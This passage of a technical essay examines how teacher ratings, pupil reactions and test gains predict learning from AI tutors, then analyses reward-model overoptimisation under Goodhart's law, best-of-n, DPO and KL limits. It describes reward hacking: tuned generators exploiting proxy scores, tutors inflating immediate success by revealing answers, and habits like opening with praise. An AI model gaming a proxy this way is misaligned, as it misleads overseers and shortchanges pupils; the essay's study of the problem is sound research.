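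We can estimate what imperfect validity does to the preference pairs. Let *v* be the correlation between the panel's considered judgement of an explanation and how much pupils learn from it. If the panel's average has reliability $\rho_k$, it correlates with learning at $v\sqrt{\rho_k}$. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, the panel picks the explanation that teaches more with probability

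$$\tfrac12 + \frac{\arcsin\!\big(v\sqrt{\rho_k}\big)}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation of judgement with learning | One teacher | Four teachers | Unlimited teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 58% | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.5, replacing four teachers with an unlimited number raises the share of right answers only from 63% to 67%. Keeping the same four teachers but raising the correlation to 0.7 would increase that share slightly more. So if learning is the target, a team that already has four teachers may gain more from asking them better questions than from recruiting others. None of the studies of AI-written material below estimates *v*.

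### Liking, immediate success and later performance

Studies of AI teaching material use at least four measures of success, and people often treat one as if it were another.

| Measure | Example from the fraction product | How it can be high without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher rating | The panel gives the explanation 4.5 out of 5 | It reads well, but pupils skim it |
| Pupil liking | The pupil clicks a thumbs-up | It is short, friendly or gives the answer |
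| Immediate success | The pupil changes 2/5 to 5/6 | The pupil copied 5/6 from the explanation |
| Later unaided performance | A week later, the pupil adds 1/4 and 2/5 without help | The pupil learned it somewhere else |

Only the last of these is close to the target, and a comparison group can fix its weakness. If pupils are randomly assigned to two groups that get different explanations, learning from elsewhere should help both groups about equally.

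Coyne and colleagues found that teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to comments that students liked, 3.83 to those they disliked, and 4.04 to those they viewed without reacting. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625), but it went in the direction we would expect if teachers and students partly agreed. Students disliked only about 45 comments in the whole course, so the data can't rule out a modest link. Teachers rated the template comments more than a point below the GPT-4o comments in the balanced sample, yet students reacted to them almost as positively, with likes making up 90% of reactions to the templates and 93% and 95% for the two GPT-4o systems. Without a measure of learning, we can't tell whether the teachers or the students were better judges.

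Immediate success is more objective than liking, but a tutor can produce it by giving the answer away. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, examined 10,235 submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's code failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could try again. The researchers had GPT-4.1 judge whether the student's next version used the advice and applied it correctly. They also had it score each comment on eight qualities of good teaching, one of which was not revealing the answer. (These scores therefore came from an AI judge and not from teachers.)

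Comments that scored well on teaching quality were more likely to influence the student's next version, but not much more likely to lead to a correct change. The exception was revealing the answer, which made a correct change more likely. With the tutor used in 2024, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they took up from comments that revealed the answer, and 50.9% from comments that didn't. With the 2025 tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%, although the published rates imply that at most about 25 of its comments revealed an answer. Niousha and colleagues suggest that students who were shown the answer were copying. A team that measured learning by immediate success would conclude that its tutor should reveal more answers.

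The researchers also report that students' helpfulness ratings were more strongly associated with their use of the advice than with its teaching quality. The evidence for this is weak, because two statistical models, one based on teaching quality and one on use of the advice, explained almost the same tiny share of the variation in the ratings (pseudo-R² of 0.0048 and 0.0047). The highest rating students could give was "helpful, all fixed", so the ratings partly measure immediate success as well as liking.

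A trial in five UK secondary schools shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 answered maths questions on the online platform Eedi. Pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's LearnLM in which a human tutor checked every message the model wrote.

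| Result | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutoring beat hints by 26 percentage points on the second attempt, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Some of this drop is expected, because help with one topic has a limited effect on the next. Still, most of the advantage on the second attempt probably came from the tutor staying until the pupil reached the answer.

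The two measures can even give opposite results. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues found that unrestricted AI help improved high-school pupils' work while they had it, but on later tests without the AI, these pupils did worse than those who had never had access. In *Launched*, Eedi cites this result as a reason for restricting its AI tutor to the specific idea a pupil has just got wrong.

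### Do experts and exam results favour the same AI tutors?

Many expert comparisons involve no real learners. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team had 189 educators role-play as learners with pairs of AI models, then had 206 experts judge which model better supported the learner's goals. This can show which model experts prefer for teaching, but not how much a pupil would have learned, because educators played the learners.

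*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of evidence. In one study, 2,383 participants prepared for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Each student took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with different questions. In a separate study, 51 expert tutors completed 2,028 reviews of lesson plans. In each review, an expert saw a student's first test and compared two plans that different AI tutors had written for that student, with the tutors' names hidden. Five of the eight criteria were about planning, such as whether the most important concepts came first, and three were about the practice problems, such as whether the answers were correct.

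The experts distinguished the AI tutors clearly, with non-overlapping confidence intervals for most pairs, and particularly favoured Anthropic's Opus models. The learning gains were much closer together. The table shows seven of the 12 AI tutors that taught both halves of the exam, along with the human tutors and the control group.

| Tutor | Place among the 12 AI tutors | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
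|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (extra-high reasoning) | 1 | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 15.4 | 13.1 to 17.8 |
| Human tutors | | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (reasoning off) | 6 | 13.6 | 11.3 to 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Opus 5 | 10 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12 | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| No tutoring | | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

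Northcutt and colleagues don't report a correlation between the experts' ranking and the ranking by learning gains. They also found no significant difference in learning gains among the 12 AI tutors (p = 0.755), so there is no reliable learning ranking to compare with the experts' ranking. That p value is corrected for multiple tests, and the published intervals suggest that the uncorrected value was nearer 0.25. The tutors may therefore differ a little, but the data can't show which are better. The three Opus tutors came first, sixth and tenth on learning, which at least doesn't suggest a close match between the rankings.

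The study does not show that the experts' preferences were unrelated to learning, because it would probably have missed even a perfect relationship. The 12 average gains have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.2. By a rough calculation, even if the experts had ranked the tutors perfectly by their true ability to teach, their ranking would correlate with the measured gains at only 0.3 to 0.4. Only eleven of these tutors have both kinds of result, and with eleven tutors a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

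The results limit how much the experts' preferences could matter when choosing between these models. The highest and lowest average gains differed by four points, and much of that gap was probably chance. The average benefit of AI tutoring over no tutoring was about six points. A company that replaced the experts' least favourite tutor with their favourite might therefore see little change in exam results, although a larger difference in the quality of the material could have a larger effect.

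The experts also judged only the lesson plans and the practice problems in them, while students spent the hour chatting with the tutor. Even good judgements of the plans might fail to predict gains if the conversation mattered more. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that reply speed helps explain why students learned well from tutors with poor scores for teaching quality. In the quantitative sessions, students wrote more when the tutor answered quickly. Students who wrote more also solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more tended to improve more on the second test.

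The study's own figures suggest that reply time explains very little. A reply time ten seconds longer was associated with 5.2 fewer messages per session. Ten more messages were associated with 0.52 more correct practice problems, and ten more correct problems with a gain 5.6 points higher. Multiplied together, these figures imply that a ten-second delay lowers a student's gain by about 0.15 points. The slowest AI tutor, GPT-5.5 Pro, took 31 seconds to reply and had the second-highest gain. Students who understand the material also solve more practice problems, so the causation between solving problems and learning may partly run the other way.

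### Signs of good teaching and the accuracy of examples

Teachers could rate material by looking for visible signs of good teaching, but these may be a poor guide to how much students learn. Northcutt and colleagues checked the transcripts for six signs chosen from research on learning, such as asking students to explain their reasoning and inviting them to try a problem early on. On average, each sign appeared in 89% of Opus 5's sessions, the highest rate of any tutor, but Opus 5 came tenth of 12 on learning. The human tutors' average was only 61%, and they invited an early attempt in only 10% of sessions, yet their students gained slightly more than the average AI tutor's students.

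The comparison between human and AI tutors is not quite fair, because the humans spoke over video and the AIs typed. The researchers also detected the signs with simple rules about wording and the order of turns, which don't distinguish a well-timed question from a pointless one. A teacher using a checklist could also fail to distinguish them.

Giving the AI tutors more detailed teaching instructions had no clear effect on learning either, though teachers would probably have approved of those instructions. In an early pilot, students gained 14.3 points when the tutors had minimal instructions and 8.9 points when they had expanded ones, which told the tutors, for example, to have students attempt a problem before getting a hint. Two later AI tutors did better with the expanded instructions, by about four points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the later groups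 took part at different times.

Students could press a button to dispute an AI tutor's answer to a practice problem. In the quantitative half, tutors whose examples the experts considered more accurate had fewer disputed answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 12 tutors. In the verbal half, where students disputed very few answers, the correlation was 0.41 and not significant. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, and fewer disputes don't necessarily mean that students learned more, but this is still good evidence that experts' accuracy ratings reflect something students notice, at least in maths.

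### When the explanation was wrong

In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly little sign that accuracy mattered for learning among university physics students. After a test on forces and motion, one group discussed each of their wrong answers with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed the history of physics with it. The researchers warned everyone that the AI could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. The two groups had started about level, but on a second test straight afterwards the first group scored 73.2% and the control group 62.7%.

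Six physics graduate students then graded all 822 conversations about the wrong answers. They judged that the AI had explained the key concept clearly in 55% of them, touched on it in 25%, missed it in 9% and explained it incorrectly in 11%. Each question on the first test had a partner on the second that tested the same concept, so Weijers and colleagues could check whether better explanations led to more correct answers. Students did about equally well on the partner question whichever grade the explanation had received.

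The researchers suggest that thinking through a concept in conversation mattered more than the explanation itself. This fits with the graders' other comments, which criticized the AI for giving long, generic explanations and rarely asking students to elaborate. The students who used it still improved substantially more than the control group.

The result is weaker than it looks as evidence against expert judgement. Only about 93 conversations contained an incorrect explanation of the key concept, so the success rate after them is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger, because each student contributed about 12 conversations. One person graded each conversation, and grading errors would hide part of any real effect. The students also knew that the AI was unreliable, so they may have checked what it told them. A ten-year-old using the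 fraction product would probably trust it more.

The graders also thought that in 6% of conversations the student had learned the concept incorrectly, so the study gives no reason to accept mistakes in teaching material. But it does suggest that a rating of how well a text explains something may leave out much of what makes a conversation useful. Whether students liked a conversation was no better as a guide to its accuracy, since they rated 91% of conversations as helpful even though about 20% contained at least one false statement about physics.

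### What tutors' approval showed in the Eedi trials

The best evidence for expert judgement comes from the Eedi schools trial. Seventeen expert tutors supervised LearnLM, revising its drafts where needed until they would have been happy to send them themselves. They passed 76.4% of 3,617 drafts with no changes or changes of one or two characters. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those with a human tutor on all three outcomes. They did 5.5 points better on the first question of the next topic (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), and the researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%.

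The tutors were therefore approving messages that worked, at least when combined with their own corrections. If expert approval had been badly misleading, pupils with LearnLM would probably have done worse than those with human tutors. This is encouraging for a company that only wants to know whether its material is good enough to use.

But the LearnLM trial can't show that higher-rated messages teach better. Tutors approved or rewrote every message that pupils received in the LearnLM sessions, so there was no comparison group that received rejected drafts. The unsupervised model might have done just as well, or much worse. Approval also doesn't show which of two acceptable explanations is better, which a team needs to know to tune a generator.

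The tutors also had information that a panel usually lacks, because they were watching a conversation with a real pupil. Of their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, usually to avoid exasperating the pupil, and 19.5% changed the tone. In interviews, the tutors praised LearnLM for asking probing questions, and some had learned new ways to teach from it. But they often had to cut the questions short because pupils had the answer and wanted to move on. A panel that read the same drafts without a pupil waiting would probably have rated the extra questions highly, and the team would then have tuned the model to ask more of them.

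In 2026, Eedi began a larger, 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools. According to its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the main outcome is pupils' scores on STAR Maths, an independent standardised test, adjusted for their starting scores. One group receives fixed content, one has human tutors, and two have an AI tutor supervised by humans. In one of the two AI groups, the tutor also has information about the pupil's earlier performance and misconceptions. Eedi promised results for summer 2026.

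This design should give much better evidence on whether supervised AI tutoring improves attainment. It will give less evidence about ratings, because a human tutor again reviews every AI message, but comparing the two AI groups could still help. If tutors approve the same share of drafts in both groups but pupils learn more in one, then the approval rate doesn't capture something that matters for learning.

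### What classroom observers can predict

Education researchers have long asked whether experts can recognise good teaching in a classroom. Kane and Staiger (2012), in *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, compared five instruments for scoring lessons. On all five, teachers with higher scores tended to have pupils who made larger gains, but the relationships were modest.

In *Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?* (2011), Strong, Gargani and Hacıfazlıoğlu showed judges recordings of teachers whose pupils had made large or small gains. The judges agreed closely with one another but were poor at identifying the more effective teachers, so agreement among raters does not show that their ratings are valid. Some specific items about teaching behaviour did predict pupils' gains, so expert judges may give more useful ratings when asked narrower questions than when asked for an overall verdict.

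Scoring a teacher's lessons differs from comparing two written explanations. A lesson is more complicated, and pupils' gains over a year depend on far more than what an observer sees in an hour. But classroom observers can often see how pupils respond, while a panel that reads explanations can't, so it would be optimistic to assume that the panel's ratings predict learning better than observers' scores do.

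### Rewarding what pupils do next

If teachers' predictions are unreliable, a team could try to reward the pupils' results directly. Scarlatos and colleagues took a step in this direction by basing half of their AI tutor's score on the predicted probability that the pupil's next answer would be correct. A model can make this prediction for thousands of possible messages, more than any classroom trial could test.

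The prediction is another proxy. The model may be wrong about what the student will do, especially when the tuned tutor writes messages unlike those in the model's training data. Even a perfect prediction would cover only immediate success. For example, a student who is told "The answer is 5/6. Now you write it" will almost certainly give a correct next answer but learn almost nothing about fractions.

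Scarlatos and colleagues' rubric score guards against this only if it has enough weight. Suppose the message that gives the answer away has a 0.98 predicted chance of producing a correct reply and a rubric score of 0.1. The earlier question about giving both fractions the same bottom number has a 0.6 chance and a rubric score of 0.9. The message that gives the answer away would score higher overall if the team put more than about 68% of the weight on the predicted chance of a correct reply. The Berkeley results suggest this risk is realistic, since students there were most successful with comments that revealed the answer.

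A reward based on later unaided performance would be much harder to exploit this way, but it is extremely noisy. Suppose 66.2% of pupils can answer a later question after one explanation and 60.7% can after another, the same gap as between LearnLM and the human tutors on Eedi. If the team tests each explanation on a different pupil, both pupils will succeed or both will fail 53% of the time. When their results differ, the pupil who saw the better explanation is the one who succeeds only 56% of the time. By the earlier rule of thumb, 300 pairs with different results, which would take about 1,300 pupils to collect, carry as much information as four correct labels.

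However, this noise shrinks as more pupils take part, because things like a bad night's sleep affect each pupil independently. If all four teachers shared a preference for polished explanations, it would remain in the ratings however many explanations they read. A small team with four teachers and a few classes has little choice but to rely on ratings or predictions. A product with hundreds of thousands of users could collect enough later answers to learn which explanations work, if it assigned explanations to pupils at random and waited for the results.

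## How much tuning a small set of ratings can support

A team with ratings from only four teachers can still tune its generator heavily, because a reward model trained on those ratings can score any number of new explanations. The usual warning against this is Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an example. Exam results normally track what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their results without adding to their knowledge.

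The law covers two effects. Random error in a score shrinks the gains from tuning, because the explanation with the top score got there partly by luck, and this wastes some of the team's effort. The gains reverse when tuning reaches explanations that the score misjudges. The score then rises while the explanations get worse, and the team would have done better to stop sooner.

### Gains that shrink

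Suppose the generator writes 16 explanations of a pupil's error and the team keeps the one with the highest score. Let the score *S* and the target *T* be jointly normal (bell curves with a straight-line relationship) with correlation *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The expected target value of an explanation with score *s* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = r\,s.$$

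On average, the highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the target by 1.77*r*.

In the fraction product, *r* is found by multiplying two correlations. The average of four teachers' ratings had a reliability of 0.63 in the earlier example, so it correlates at √0.63 = 0.79 with the panel's considered judgement. If this judgement correlates at 0.3 with how much pupils learn, and the rating errors are unrelated to learning, then *r* is 0.79 × 0.3, or about 0.24.

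| Drafts to choose from | KL divergence (at most) | Apparent gain | Gain in considered judgement | Gain in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 2.57 | 0.77 |

With 16 drafts, the team sees a gain of 1.77, while the gain in pupils' learning is 0.42, less than a quarter as much. The learning gain is measured relative to the spread between explanations, not between pupils. If explanations of the same error differ little in how much they teach, a gain of 0.42 could be too small to notice in a classroom.

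The table is also optimistic because it assumes the four teachers rated every draft. In practice, a reward model scores the drafts, which adds its own errors. If its scores correlated at 0.6 with the panel's considered judgement, best-of-16 would raise learning by only 0.32.

In this model, further tuning does no harm as long as *r* is positive, because each extra point of score adds *r* to the expected target, however high the score already is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of the proxy's gain that is real equals the proxy's reliability, which is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. If noise were the only problem, the true reward would always rise with the proxy, but more slowly.

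### Gains that reverse

The gain can decline only if the errors behave differently, for example if they are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a phrase that raises the reward model's score far above that of any normal explanation, though the draft teaches no better or worse than average. The chance that at least one draft contains such a phrase is 0.16% among 16 drafts and 63% among 10,000, and whenever one does, a draft with the phrase is selected. With the correlations used above, the expected gain in learning is 0.70 for best-of-1,000, 0.34 for best-of-10,000 and close to zero for best-of-100,000.

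Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out the general case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With heavy-tailed errors, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no KL divergence from the original and still be no better, because an occasional output with an extremely high score is enough to raise the average. With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps raising quality.

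The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to be light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. They also searched for text that would get a high reward. If 1% of outputs had been the highest-scoring text they found, the KL divergence would have been about 13 and the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. These results make rare, extreme scores less of a worry. But Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models' errors are probably not independent of quality, as their favourable result assumes, so that result may not apply either.

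Independent errors in the score can at worst reduce the gain from tuning to zero. Tuning can make explanations worse than the original generator's only if the errors depend on the explanation's content, for instance because the score leaves out something that matters. Suppose an explanation shows a share *c* of the steps and leaves the rest to the pupil, and learning is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), so pupils learn most when it shows half the steps. The score counts only the steps shown. If the original explanations show 30% of the steps, tuning at first increases learning, by about 19% when *c* reaches 0.5. If tuning continues until they show 90%, the score has tripled but learning is 57% lower than at the start.

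Karwowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a proxy that leaves out some relevant features can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The lesson-planning index of Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz left out one such feature, what the pupil had already done.

When a system is optimised for a proxy, the true reward often, but not always, rises and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues simulated agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and optimised them for proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on which worlds and rewards the researchers chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens with language models.

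### True reward that rises and then falls

Measuring a reversal in a language model takes a huge number of judgements, because someone has to assess the outputs at every stage of tuning. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

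The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how soon the decline starts. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

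The two coefficients correspond roughly to the two effects. Random error makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and $\alpha$ reflects this. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score, and so most of $\beta$, to outputs unlike those the proxy scored accurately. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, and more data also reduced overoptimisation. Larger generators gained less from tuning, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

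The results for small data sets are discouraging for a panel of four. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons (the fraction product has 300), reward models of every size predicted the gold labels little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Going over the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

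But 2,000 isn't a fixed threshold. The prompts covered a broad range of tasks, and a reward model for fraction errors has much less to learn. Today's reward models also usually start from better language models. The university course feedback in Woodrow and colleagues' study improved with about 1,400 pairs a round, although assistants had written most of the winning texts.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the value of fresh ratings. If a team covers the same distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$, provided that the coefficients stay the same across rounds. The gain comes entirely from postponing the decline. New rounds don't reduce the loss from random error, because each new reward model has random errors too. The researchers didn't test this prediction.

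### How the limit depends on the number of pairs

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They prove, in a simplified model of tuning, that the gain in gold reward can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the fraction product |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$ | Average gold reward after tuning, minus the average before | How much better the panel would find the new explanations, on its considered judgement |
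| $\sigma$ | Standard deviation of gold reward across outputs | How much explanations vary in considered quality |
| $K$ | KL divergence allowed from the original generator | How far tuning may move the generator |
| $M$ | Number of comparisons | 300 |
| $p$ | Chance that any given output is a candidate answer to a new prompt | How much of what the panel rated carries over to a new error |

The formula takes the smaller of two limits, one of which depends on *K*. A generator that moves by at most *K* can't raise its average reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much the team knows about quality.

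The number of rated pairs, *M*, limits what the team can know. *M* pairs contain at most 2*M* different outputs, of which about 2*pM* are candidate answers to a new prompt. The ratings give no information about other outputs, so the team can only expect those to be average. The team can do no better than pick the best of the relevant outputs it has rated, and the best of *m* draws from a bell curve is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of using an unrated, average output. The proof covers both exact and noisy labels. It also covers any way of using the comparisons, so the limit applies to DPO as well as to separate reward models.

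With 300 pairs and *p* = 0.05, 2*pM* is 30, the logarithm of 31 is 3.43, and the data limit on the gain is 2.62$\sigma$. With 3,000 pairs, the limit is 3.38$\sigma$. Ten times as many ratings therefore raise the limit by 29%, but each teacher would have to work for 200 hours instead of 20. If considered judgement kept its correlation of 0.3 with learning, the limit on the gain in learning would rise from 0.79 to 1.01 standard deviations.

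With 300 pairs, the upper bound on the gold reward stops rising at a KL divergence of 3.43, which best-of-83 sampling already reaches. Beyond that point, the gold reward itself may fall.

The value of *p* matters about as much as the number of pairs.

| Pairs | Limit if *p* = 0.01 | Limit if *p* = 0.05 | Limit if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.97σ | 2.62σ | 3.10σ |
| 3,000 | 2.87σ | 3.38σ | 3.77σ |
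| 30,000 | 3.58σ | 4.00σ | 4.33σ |

Nobody has measured *p* for explanations of fraction errors, and 0.05 is only an illustration. Aouad and colleagues call *p* a stylised measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts. In their model, an output either is or isn't a candidate answer to a new prompt, and a rating of one output gives no information about another. A real reward model can learn from rated explanations of 1/2 + 1/3 that explanations should name the pupil's error, and apply that to explanations it has never seen. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how slowly the ceiling rises than for setting a KL limit.

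The upper bound also doesn't predict the actual gain. Aouad and colleagues show that a suitably designed data set allows gains that grow at the same rate as the bound, but their guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4. At *p* = 0.05 this takes at least 3,200 pairs, so the theory guarantees no particular gain for the fraction product. Wrong labels don't change the upper bound, but they make it harder to approach.

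### What the experiment measured

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. A smaller language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts on coding, mathematics, creative writing and other topics, and the annotator compared pairs of these responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy achieved at any *n*.

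For the smallest proxy with exact labels, they fitted four curves to ten data points, each curve with two free parameters.

| Growth of the peak gain with *M* | R² (1 is a perfect fit) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. For this proxy, they don't establish whether $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$ is the better fit, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. With the two larger proxies and exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. The R² for $\sqrt{\log M}$ ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and optimisation method. Either curve implies steeply diminishing returns to more ratings.

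The good fit is reassuring because the gold rewards did not exactly follow the bell curves that were assumed. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

Three features of the design make it a poor guide to what four teachers would achieve. The annotator was a model that applied a single standard, unaffected by fatigue, and the researchers leave human preferences to future work. They also picked the best *n* for each proxy by looking at the gold reward. A team could do this only by asking its teachers to judge new outputs at every step, and if it guesses the stopping point instead, it will usually gain less. Finally, the researchers increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set came from two prompts. The fraction product's 300 pairs come from 300 different errors, so each pair may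 be considerably more informative.

### Why DPO is not exempt

DPO can also lead to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the generator to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often the generated summaries beat ones written by people. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

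The smallest generator showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin between the two outputs, also overoptimised less than DPO. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tries another remedy, adjusting the penalty for each pair separately and making it heavier where the preference between the two outputs looks confused.

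The DPO loss depends only on the outputs in the rated pairs, so a few hundred pairs leave nearly all possible text unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. Suppose the original generator gave the first two responses equal probability. Any tuned generator that still gives them equal probability then achieves the lowest possible loss. It could produce each of them half the time, or it could always produce the third, which nobody has rated.

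A teacher panel produces this kind of data if two teachers prefer explaining, two prefer asking, and the team enters each vote separately. DPO then doesn't push the generator towards either style, or even keep it using them. In practice the generator starts from sensible text and training makes small changes, so it is unlikely to write nonsense after one short round. The risk grows with the number of training steps.

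A team also can't tell when to stop tuning by checking how well the tuned generator predicts preferences. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between that accuracy and the win rate for DPO, and the training loss was no better a guide. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but performance still peaked and then declined.

### Stopping early and staying close

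If the true reward rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop tuning near the peak. But the proxy score keeps rising past that point, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in their simulated worlds. Any such guarantee requires an assumption about how far the proxy can be from the true reward, and a team with 300 pairs would largely have to guess that distance. A cautious team will stop early and give up some of the possible gain.

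In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty affected real quality much like stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

A KL limit is also hard to transfer from one method to another. In those experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a limit that works for best-of-n could be much too tight for reinforcement learning.

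A generator can stay close to the original and still change for the worse. Suppose 10% of the original explanations open with praise, and the reward model wrongly scores these higher. A generator that always opens with praise and is otherwise unchanged has moved by a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, well within the 3.43 worked out above. A tight limit may even favour such simple habits. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the rewards implied by DPO tracked length more closely when the KL budget was small. The limit can also block a useful change, such as a way to show unlike denominators that the original generator almost never used.

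### Several reward models trained on one panel

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models make different errors, an explanation that scores too high on one is unlikely to score too high on the rest. The team can average the scores or use a pessimistic reward, which lowers an explanation's score when the models rate it differently. Two common pessimistic rewards are the lowest score and the average minus the standard deviation.

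Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with ensembles of five reward models. They trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But for summaries and helpful dialogue, two reward models made from different language models ranked different outputs first out of 16 more than half the time. So the output that a single reward model ranks first depends a lot on chance, even if the model looks accurate.

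Combining scores from several reward models improved the summaries chosen by best-of-n. Summaries chosen using a single large reward model beat the original generator's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a language model and 90% for ensembles whose members didn't. Taking the plain average of the scores usually worked about as well as any other method, including pessimistic scoring.

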